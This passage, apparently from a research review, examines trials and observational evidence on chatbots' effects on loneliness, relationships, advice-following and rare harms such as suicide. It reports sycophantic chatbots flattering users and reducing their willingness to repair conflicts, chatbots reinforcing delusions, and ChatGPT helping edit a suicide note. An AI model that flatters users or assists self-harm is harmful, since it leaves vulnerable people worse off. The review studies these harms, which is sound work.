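The paper's results on heavy use are only correlations, including the finding that the benefits of voice disappear with heavy use. People who talked a lot to a formal voice may differ from people who talked a lot to a lively one.

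#### Sycophancy and other people

Ibrahim and colleagues found small effects on how people saw their relationships and no detectable effect on how much time they spent with others. The intervals in the table are approximate and were calculated on the assumption that the four groups were the same size.

| Outcome after or during three weeks | Sycophantic version compared with neutral (d) | Approximate 95% interval |
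|---|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from AI rather than close friends and family | 0.19 higher | 0.04 to 0.34 higher |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower | 0.05 to 0.35 lower |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | 0.23 lower to 0.07 higher |
| Time spent with others | 0.03 lower | 0.18 lower to 0.12 higher |

People felt better right after talking to the sycophantic version, but, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, general emotional well-being did not differ between the versions.

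Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied with others because the chatbot made feeling understood seem easy. People who used the neutral version felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. This gap was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic version, and in a statistical analysis the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomized only the chatbot. Someone who had a bad week with friends might feel less understood by them and enjoy their company less, whatever the chatbot did.

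A separate experiment with 592 people supports part of the explanation. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26). The researchers did not check whether people later talked to their friends, partners or relatives about the problem.

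Cheng and colleagues found a more direct effect on relationships. A single interaction with sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. An exploratory analysis in the study's 2025 preprint suggests that one reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues seems to contradict this. Among 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not increase blame for the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with the neutral version. Both results could be right, because someone can understand a friend's view and still not want to apologize. Part of the earlier effects could also come from comparison versions that pushed back, since Ibrahim and colleagues say that previous work compared sycophantic models with default or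 challenging ones. A developer would need to know which explanation is correct, because removing flattery will not be enough if pushback is what makes people more willing to repair a conflict.

Personalization may also affect how people view human advice. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking people for advice over the five days, but the group with questionnaire profiles did not. By the end, the profile group's comfort with asking experts, relative to its comfort with chatbots, was 0.30 points higher than the control group's (0.08 to 0.52). The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. They did not test this explanation, and the result was one of only a few differences among many comparisons.

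### What people prefer and how they fare

Several of these trials show how a company could choose the wrong version by relying on users' reactions. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people spent 42% more time with the engaging voice than with text, but did not become measurably less lonely. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again, although it had made them less willing to repair a conflict.

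The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives no reason to think that warmth worsens the average user's symptoms, so a company could reasonably offer a moderately warm chatbot because people enjoy it. Its main concern should be users becoming attached to the chatbot, particularly if it plans to change or withdraw the chatbot later. Sycophancy is harder to defend because people seemed to end up slightly worse off with it, even though they preferred it.

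In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic version, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the other versions were about as likely as this group to say that their version gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often called its advice objective.

One could argue that the company should respect this choice, because feeling understood is valuable in itself and some people might accept slightly less satisfying friendships in return. But they would need to know about the trade-off, and the participants chose after exchanging three messages with each version, before a harm that builds up over weeks could have affected them.

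The people who chose among the versions also did not take part in the three-week trial, so nobody knows whether the people who prefer sycophancy are the ones it harms. Researchers could find out by letting people try each version, recording which they prefer, and then assigning versions at random. Letting users choose would solve the problem if the sycophantic version harmed only people who disliked it, but would make the harm more common if it harmed the people who preferred it.

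### Objections to the trials

#### Paid volunteers and assigned topics

Paid participants may not care about their chatbot as real users do, although 33% of those in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Low use is a more serious problem. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 5.3 minutes a day when the minimum was five, so most were probably doing only what the study required. Such a trial can show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot briefly every day, but not to people who choose to talk to it for hours.

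Ibrahim and colleagues found no stronger effects of sycophancy on their primary outcomes among people who had weaker social networks, were more agreeable or trusted AI advice more. This is only mildly reassuring, because the trial could have missed a group that fared considerably worse. Comparing the effect between two halves of a sample means estimating it in each half and subtracting, which gives twice the standard error of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the halves would take about 1,570 people per version, and the trial had about 340.

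Assigned topics can make an effect look larger or smaller than it would be in ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Someone who mostly asks for recipes would give a sycophantic chatbot fewer opportunities to do harm. But a person about to end a marriage may care much more about the answer than a volunteer who picked a topic from a list of 16. The trial estimates the effect of sycophancy in conversations about personal decisions, so a developer applying the result would need to know how often its users have such conversations.

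#### Older models

All of these trials used models that are now old or aging. The problem is worst for the Woebot trial, which ran in October 2023 on OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Its comparison of generative and rule-based replies is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

A trial's age matters less when it randomized a behavior that newer models can still show. Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, but a newer model could also tell people that they are right. It might do so more subtly and be harder to resist, or it might give better advice along with the praise and do less harm. The old result is a reason to test the newer model, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

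#### Small effects

An effect of 0.20 is hard to see in individual people. If satisfaction scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied with their social interactions than a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of this size could still matter for a product with a billion users.

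A better reason for caution is that the true effect may be smaller than 0.20. With about 340 people per group, an estimate had to reach roughly 0.15 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.10, any significant estimate of the drop would have been too large by at least half. Researchers also tend to draw attention to the measures that reach significance, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure among many others. It is a good candidate for the primary outcome of a new trial, which would need about 1,570 people per version to detect an effect of 0.10.

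## Trials that give people an assistant or take it away

In an access trial, researchers give an assistant to people who lack one or take it away from people who already use one. Both designs measure the assistant's total effect, meaning everything that changes in someone's life because they have it, including the time it saves and the phone calls to friends it replaces.

### Why take an assistant away

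Trials that give people an assistant work well for a new product like Therabot, which nobody in the control group could get elsewhere, but less well for ChatGPT. Adults who have never tried a general-purpose assistant are getting harder to find and may be unusual in other ways, and anyone in the control group can open one at home. Zhao and colleagues add that a trial that introduces people to AI shows only how it affects new adopters. They instead took ChatGPT away from regular users, a design that other researchers had used to study Facebook.

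Taking an assistant away does not fully reverse the effect of giving it. Someone who stops using an assistant after two years keeps the habits they formed, and may miss the assistant or enjoy the break. Their colleagues still have assistants, so the result may not show what would happen if everyone stopped.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, ran their trial between May and July 2026. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and enrolled 625. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The last condition probably excluded many of the people who depend on AI most.

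The researchers grouped people by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT, then randomly assigned 306 to two weeks without AI assistants and 319 to one day. They had the control group give up AI for a day partly to reduce demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. But people assigned to two weeks without AI could still guess what the study was about.

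A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants in Chrome. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which revealed messages sent from a phone. It could not detect someone using a different assistant on their phone, so the researchers also asked participants. Of those who finished the trial, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. A single message counted as a violation, so some of those who did not comply fully may have used very little AI. Even if the people who did not comply fully got no benefit, the fall in loneliness among those who did would be only about 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the whole group.

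| Outcome | Two weeks without AI compared with one day (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower | 0.03 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | 0.18 higher | 0.02 |
| Social support | 0.10 higher | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 higher | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Daily time spent working | 0.05 lower | 0.58 |

The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or general psychological well-being. They had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so they could easily have missed a small one. The loneliness result is also imprecise. If its p-value comes from a two-sided test, the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.19.

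Most participants (84.4%) said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of people in the two-week group described turning to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42.3% reported little or no change. An exploratory analysis linked more time socializing in the first week to less loneliness at the end. However, the researchers did not randomize socializing, and people who already felt less lonely may have socialized more.

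Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but the time they spent on it each day made no difference. Long use may change people's routines in ways that a trial of new adopters would miss. The larger drop may also reflect differences between early adopters and other people.

#### After people could use AI again

Two weeks after the trial ended, 442 people answered another survey. The two-week group was still less lonely, now by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02), and also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. The gap in loneliness had not shrunk once people could use AI again, which is a little odd. Perhaps they had revived friendships or kept their AI use down.

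The two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the control group (by 0.43 standard deviations), but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The records cover fewer people and only one assistant, so both findings could be correct. But people who had just given up AI for two weeks might also overstate how much they had cut back, and the same tendency could affect their answers about loneliness.

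#### Changes to the registered analysis

Zhao and colleagues had registered a plan to compare the groups at the end of the two weeks, adjusting for baseline scores. Their main analysis instead used every survey wave, so it estimates the average difference during the two weeks, and it also adjusted for demographic variables. Both changes are reasonable ways to gain precision, and the researchers disclosed them. They report that results were consistent without the demographic variables, and their weighted analysis checking for unequal dropout was closer to the registered one. Still, with a p-value of 0.03, the main result might not have been statistically significant under a slightly different analysis.

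OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant. The researchers say OpenAI had no role in the study, and the results are unfavorable to its product.

### Following a chatbot's advice

An assistant can change what people do without making them feel better. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants returned for a survey two to three weeks later.

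At the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The figure was still above 60% when an automated grader rated the advice as high-stakes. But 59.5% of the hobbies group also said they had followed advice, so some people may say yes to this question easily.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobbies group. By the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group had become noticeably more depressed or anxious.

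The paper's full title says that AI advice does not improve well-being, which is broader than what the trial tested. The trial found that discussing a problem with GPT-4o was no better in the long run than chatting with it about hobbies. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so this was not an access trial, and it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little compared with no conversation, or neither did.

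People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who ignored it, but the gap was at least as large in the hobbies group. A company that compared users who followed its advice with users who ignored it in its own data might wrongly credit the advice for the difference.

The trial also tested three behavior changes at once. Luettgau and colleagues varied whether the chatbot had safety-oriented instructions, whether it gave concrete steps, and whether it had personal information about the user. Each of the eight advice groups got a different combination, so every participant contributed to all three comparisons. If the groups were equal in size, each comparison had about 1,000 people whose chatbot had the feature and another 1,000 whose chatbot did not. A developer can use this design to test several changes with fewer participants than separate trials would need,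 as long as the changes don't interact strongly.

Only personal information had a detectable effect on whether people followed the advice or on their later well-being. It raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08). But people who got personalized advice ended up no better off than the hobbies group (a difference of 0.00, from −0.06 to 0.06). A company that had compared only advice with and without personal information could have reported an improvement in well-being without knowing that conversations about hobbies would have done as much.

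The researchers also screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. After reviewing the flagged replies, they judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, these would have reached 22 participants. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when people receive bad advice, although the high rate of compliance suggests that many would follow it.

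### A year with a maternal health chatbot

Two or three weeks may be too short for an assistant to improve someone's life, but a much longer trial by Norell and colleagues in JAMA Network Open also found no benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups, all pregnant or with a baby under six months old, to a chatbot called Rosie or a monthly children's book club (Gallagher, 2026, *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*). Rosie answered questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development in an earlier pilot with 29 women (*Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*).

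After 12 months, anxiety on the GAD-7 was 0.10 points higher in the chatbot group (95% interval −0.77 to 0.96), and depression on the PHQ-9 was 0.23 points lower (−1.05 to 0.59). Both intervals rule out an average worsening of one point or more, which is fairly good evidence that Rosie did not harm the typical participant's mental health. The trial provides much weaker evidence about serious illness. Moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common in the chatbot group, but the interval runs from 0.70 to 2.36, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 30% lower to more than twice as high.

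Rosie might not have improved these scores because the median participant started at 2 on the GAD-7 and 3 on the PHQ-9, which left little room for improvement. The control group could also contact study staff, and Norell and colleagues say that this and the monthly books may have narrowed the difference. Therabot's users had clinical symptoms and the researchers compared them with a waitlist, so the two trials do not contradict each other.

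Rosie's users earned 50 cents per question, up to $45, and 98.4% asked at least one. Ordinary users would not have this incentive. Participants who used Rosie more were also more anxious, by 1.63 points, but the researchers did not randomize how much each person used it, and anxious parents may have more questions.

One secondary result looked like harm. Among people who were pregnant when they joined, the chatbot group reported 40% more pregnancy complications (2% to 92% more), though an analysis of all the surveys did not show this. The result could be due to chance. Norell and colleagues also suggest that the chatbot may have made people more aware of their symptoms, so they might have reported more complications without having more. Participants reported all the outcomes themselves, so the trial cannot show whether complications actually increased, though medical records might.

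### AI tutors

Education researchers can avoid some of these problems because they measure outcomes with tests, but their results also vary widely. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with an AI tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.49), and stronger students gained more. That gain includes the effects of the tablets, the work in pairs and the teachers' lesson plans as well as the tutor, and Google replaced the tutor's underlying model partway through. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found gains of only 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains resembled those from practicing on the same website without AI. The tutor coached students instead of giving them answers, but every student with access got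 the same tutor, so the trial cannot show whether coaching helped. Results were better in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), in which instructors built their own AI tools for 55 science and math classes.

### Choosing between two versions

A developer can combine an access trial of its current version with a behavior trial of a new one. If the two trials involve similar people, similar use and the same length of time, their effects add up:

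**new version compared with no assistant = current version compared with no assistant + new version compared with current version**

Suppose the current version raises loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with no assistant (0.01 to 0.19), roughly what the deactivation trial implies for ChatGPT. Suppose also that in a behavior trial with 5,000 people per version, the new version lowers loneliness by 0.05 compared with the current one (0.01 to 0.09). Together, these results imply that the new version raises loneliness by 0.05 compared with no assistant, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.15.

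The developer has a good reason to release the new version, and that reason would hold if the total effect were zero or twice as large. But the developer could not claim that people are less lonely with the new version than with no assistant. The total effect matters more for other decisions, such as whether to market the product as good for lonely people or encourage everyone to use it more.

The total effect of having an assistant is a poor guide to which of its behaviors to change. If ChatGPT makes people lonelier because they ask it questions they used to ask colleagues, making it less flattering may not help. Making it more accurate could even increase loneliness, because people would have less need to ask anyone else. Most users would probably still want the more accurate version, but a total effect on loneliness does not include what they gain from it. Zhao and colleagues found no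 significant change in working hours, but hours do not measure how much people got done.

When one trial includes both versions and a group without an assistant, as the three-week sycophancy trial did, researchers don't have to assume that two separate trials are comparable. Akbulut and colleagues did not include a group without an assistant. They attribute several of the changes they saw over five days to repeated use of the chatbot rather than to personalization, but discussing relationship problems every day could also have caused them.

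Zhao and colleagues recommend designing assistants that actively support social contact. A developer could test this by giving half the participants a version that sometimes suggests asking a friend or colleague, then counting how often people in each group see others in person. People who gave up AI regained 0.18 standard deviations of social contact. If the suggestions restored half that amount, the trial would need about 1,940 people per version to detect the effect.

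## Rare harms and observation of deployed systems

A trial with a few thousand participants can detect a change in mood or social contact, but not in suicides or psychotic episodes, because almost none will occur among the participants during the trial.

### How large a trial of rare events would be

Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year, roughly the worldwide rate, and that a version with better crisis handling might halve this. For an event that either happens or doesn't, and is rare in both groups, the sample-size formula becomes:

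**n per group = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly probabilities of death with the old and new versions. If they are 0.00010 and 0.00005, the formula gives about 470,000 people per group, followed for a year. Even then, researchers would be comparing about 47 deaths with 24.

| Events per 100,000 people a year | People per group to detect a fall by half | People per group to detect a fall by a tenth |
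|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,700 | 148,000 |
| 100 | 47,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 470,000 | 15 million |

At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, cutting suicides by a tenth among a billion chatbot users would save 10,000 lives a year, but detecting that effect would take 30 million participants. At the same rate, about 64 trials of the size and length of the one by Kirk and colleagues would be expected to include one suicide in total. A trial with no suicides offers little reassurance, because by the 3/n bound, zero suicides among 2,000 people over four weeks is compatible with a rate nearly 200 times the normal one.

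Researchers could run a smaller trial by recruiting people at high risk or by counting an event more common than death, such as hospital visits for self-harm. But researchers have a duty to help participants in danger, and that help would prevent some of the events they are trying to count. Also, a change that reduces hospital visits may not reduce deaths by the same proportion.

### Linking accounts to records

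A company with a billion users could fill both groups of the larger trial with fewer than one in a thousand of them, but its chat logs do not record the event. When someone dies, their account becomes inactive, as it would if they had switched to another chatbot. The logs show a hospital stay or a broken engagement only if the person comes back and mentions it. Anthropic found conversations in which people said they had sent a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, but such conversations don't include anyone who regretted a message and never returned.

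To count events, the company would have to match accounts to death registers or hospital records, which it could do without showing anyone a conversation. It would ask users for permission, randomly assign a model version to each user who agreed, and send the registry their names, birth dates and groups. The registry would send back only the number of deaths in each group, though it would learn that these people use the chatbot.

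If 5% of users agreed, the company would have to ask about 19 million people. A low response rate would not bias the comparison, because people would agree before learning their group, but those who agreed might not be typical users. Failed matches would also cause little bias if they were equally common in both groups, but matching only half of the accounts would double the number of people needed.

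Matching is easiest in countries such as Denmark and Sweden, where each person's health and death records carry the same identification number. But Sweden has only about 10.5 million people, so a trial there would need about one resident in eleven. In the United States, health records are spread across many hospitals and insurers.

Privacy is a serious objection because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. People in her position might say less if they thought their conversations could end up in a medical file. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI cited the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations to explain why it was not referring self-harm cases to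 the police.

Rottenberg died in February 2025. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, has urged OpenAI to let researchers read the conversations of users who have died. Families could give permission, but the user may have been hiding something from them. Companies could instead ask users for permission while they are alive, as with organ donation.

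Anthropic is testing a way for outside researchers to study conversation logs without receiving the transcripts. In a pilot that began in February 2026, the researchers write fixed questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user. Anthropic has Claude answer them for a sample of conversations, then tallies the answers or groups them by similarity. This method protects users better than sharing transcripts, but it still covers only what happened in the chat.

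### How many users show signs of crisis

Companies can count people who appear to be in trouble, even if they cannot see what happens to them. OpenAI published such estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025.

| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
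| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was 1.2 million people. In August 2026, MPR News (2026) applied the same 2025 share to 900 million users and got 1.35 million, so the increase reflects only ChatGPT's growth. The three groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

These estimates depend on how accurate the detector is. OpenAI explained that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases. Suppose that 0.10% of users are planning suicide, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 0.07% of everyone else. It will flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of the flags will be wrong. If a new version of the model halved the true share, the flagged share would fall only to 0.11%, a drop of about a quarter.

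Changing the chatbot can also affect what people reveal. A version that asks directly about suicide, as the clinicians behind VERA-MH recommend, will get more explicit answers. The flagged share could therefore rise because the chatbot is handling crises better.

The estimates do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. In any group of a billion people, some are in crisis in a given week, so the company would need to know how many of its users would have been in crisis without the chatbot.

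OpenAI's later figures on teenagers mainly describe how they use ChatGPT. In October 2026, it said that they spent less than 15 minutes a day on it on average and that fewer than 2% chatted for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), adds that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or stopped within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures work, but many conversations end within any given five minutes. To know how many teenagers stopped because of the reminder, the company would need to withhold it from a random group.

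For *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic had a model classify about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, counting conversations rather than users. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for "reality distortion," such as confirming a delusion, and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to lead people to act against their own values. Anthropic described these harms as potential because it could not confirm that anyone was harmed. It suggested interviews and randomized trials to find out more.

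Users tended to rate conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm favorably, but their ratings usually fell below average when they appeared to have acted on Claude's words or judgments. However, users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it remained satisfied. A company that relies on complaints to find harm is therefore least likely to hear from these users.

### Case reports and lawsuits

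A case report describes what happened to one person, and several have been useful early warnings. In March 2025, before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. No metric in the company's A/B tests had alerted it to the problem, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these emails did.

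A transcript can also prove that the chatbot behaved badly. Reiley found that ChatGPT had helped edit her daughter's suicide note. A developer has good reason to prevent such help, whether or not a different answer would have saved the daughter.

Case reports cannot show how often a chatbot causes a death. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, 90,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If ChatGPT raised that rate by 5%, there would be 4,500 more deaths, but nobody could pick them out by reading individual cases. If it lowered the rate by 5%, the people it saved would not appear in any case report.

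Collections of transcripts from harmed users also lack a comparison group. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of delusional users' chats, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced their beliefs. To learn whether this contributed to the delusions, researchers would need to compare the chats with those of similar people who did not become delusional. This design, called a case-control study, is efficient for rare events because it starts from people who have already experienced them.

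Lawsuits and state investigations can bring out records that researchers cannot obtain, possibly including internal tests or warnings. A court has coordinated several mental health cases against OpenAI into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed the company over users' safety. Lawsuits are a poor sample of harm, though, because a family can sue only if it knows about the conversations.

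### Lonely people and companion chatbots

Observational studies follow many people without assigning them to a treatment, so they can include a comparison, which case reports lack. Their main weakness is confounding, which occurs when something else affects both chatbot use and the outcome.

Suppose that half of 1,000 people are lonely, scoring 3 on a loneliness scale, and the other half score 2. Lonely people like having someone to talk to, so 300 of them use a chatbot heavily, compared with 100 of the others. Heavy users will average 2.75 and everyone else 2.33, even if the chatbot has no effect. If it made each heavy user 0.2 points less lonely, heavy users would still be lonelier than the rest by 0.22 points, and a researcher comparing the two groups could wrongly conclude that the chatbot makes people lonelier.

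Measuring loneliness at the start of a study helps, but it can't account for later changes that lead people to use a chatbot. Someone might move to a new city in the third month, lose touch with friends and turn to a chatbot for company.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters and companions, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey, when heavier users had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. The researchers conclude that the evidence is consistent with chatbots displacing human contact.

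The data fit the opposite explanation about as well, in which people became isolated during the year and then turned to a chatbot. Use at the start did not directly predict later well-being once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use. The two were linked through use at the second survey, which the researchers measured at the same time as later well-being. They also measured time with other people only in that survey.

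The indirect associations were also small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of initial use. Dropout was 62.9%, mostly because about 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment site Prolific and could not be contacted. Nearly all of the rest answered. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction cannot remove differences they did not measure.

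Randomized trials support part of their explanation. When Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI for two weeks, they saw other people in person more often and became slightly less lonely. This makes it more believable that AI use displaces time with other people, although most of those users wanted help with work rather than company. Companionship and roleplay together make up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic.

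By contrast, making a chatbot more companionable did not make people lonelier over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Harm might take longer than a month to develop, or depend on heavy use, which that trial did not randomize. The year-long study may also have mostly picked up people whose lives were already getting worse. Paying a random half of willing Character.AI users to stop for two months would help distinguish these explanations.

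Feeling close to a chatbot may also have little to do with being less lonely. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. Kirk and colleagues found a similar gap between closeness and loneliness in their trial. The survey measured people only once, so it cannot show whether a bond relieves loneliness in people who would otherwise be even lonelier.

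### Comparing outcomes when a version changes

A new release can change how a chatbot responds to users in crisis without an announcement. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user disclose suicidal thoughts to 17 chatbots and then refuse outside help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first, but Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half.

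Nobody knows whether this is worse for users, because repeating a hotline number might eventually persuade someone to call or might drive them away. Nepal and colleagues found that only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the person from getting it.

The simplest way to estimate a new version's effect is to compare outcomes before and after its release. This comparison assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome changed at the same time. A release in late August, for example, coincides with the start of the school year in many countries. Researchers can adjust for seasons and earlier trends, but not for changes they don't know about.

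Trends in a deployed model's logs can be hard to explain. Among Claude conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even though sycophancy had been falling with each generation of models. Anthropic could not tell whether its users had changed, different people were giving feedback, or people had become more willing to discuss personal matters.

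Before-and-after comparisons of logs can also be unreliable because a company may update its detector between the two periods. OpenAI warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It could partly avoid this problem by running the same detector on conversations from both periods.

In a staged rollout, some people get the new version before others, so those still using the old version serve as a control group for the same dates. If a company chooses the order at random, the rollout is a randomized comparison for as long as it lasts. The release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update took about a day, far too short a time to measure outcomes.

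Suppose instead that a company with a billion users kept a random 10% on the old version for three months. With complete death records and the same suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 6% in that rate. If it could link death records only for the 5% of users who had given permission, it would have the same chance of detecting a change of about 26%. It would miss smaller effects, but no recruited trial has been able to detect changes nearly as small as either of these.

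Companies often release a version by country or subscription plan, which is easier than randomizing people. Researchers can then estimate the effect from the difference in changes:

**effect = change where the new version has arrived − change where it has not**

Comparing a place that received a new version with one that did not assumes that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Canada and Australia would be a poor pair if the outcome varies with the seasons, because their seasons are opposite. National statistics also include people who never use the chatbot. If 30% of a country's people use it and a new version raises their rate of hospital visits for self-harm by 10%, the national total rises by 3%. A country with 625 such visits in three months would have about 19 more, but chance alone makes that total vary by about 25.

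### How drug regulators handle the same problem

Drug trials before approval are also too small to detect rare harms, so regulators continue to collect evidence afterward. For example, the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield was approved in the US in 1998. In trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 others developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Within a year of approval, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants, and health officials recommended suspending the vaccine. Later studies confirmed the risk and estimated it at about one extra case per 10,000 infants. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

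Officials acted before they had proof, because waiting could have cost lives. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which acting early risks locking in measures that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to harm.

Regulators use health records to test suspicions raised by reports of harm. In the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system, insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the same analysis and send back summary results. A consortium of registries could study chatbot versions in the same way.

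Drug researchers face a version of the lonely-user problem. People who take antidepressants have a higher suicide rate than people who don't, partly because doctors prescribe the drugs to depressed people. Researchers therefore often compare patients starting one antidepressant with patients starting another. The equivalent for chatbots is to compare users of two versions rather than users with non-users.

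Drug monitoring works partly because a prescription record shows which drug a patient received and when. A coroner who suspects that a chatbot contributed to a death may be able to read the conversations on the person's phone, but usually cannot tell which model version and system prompt produced the replies. Companies could keep a dated record of both for every account and release it to investigators on request.

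## Carrying a trial's result over to a new model version

A behavior trial takes months, and the company may have replaced the tested model before the results appear. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Kirk and colleagues ran theirs between April and June 2025 on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, which they acknowledge was far smaller than the leading ones.

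Both teams published quickly, within months of finishing. *Beyond the Randomized Controlled Trial*, a review of ways to test health apps, reports that randomized trials took an average of 5.5 years from enrollment to publication. At that pace, a chatbot would no longer be available by the time its trial was published.

### Keeping the model fixed during a trial

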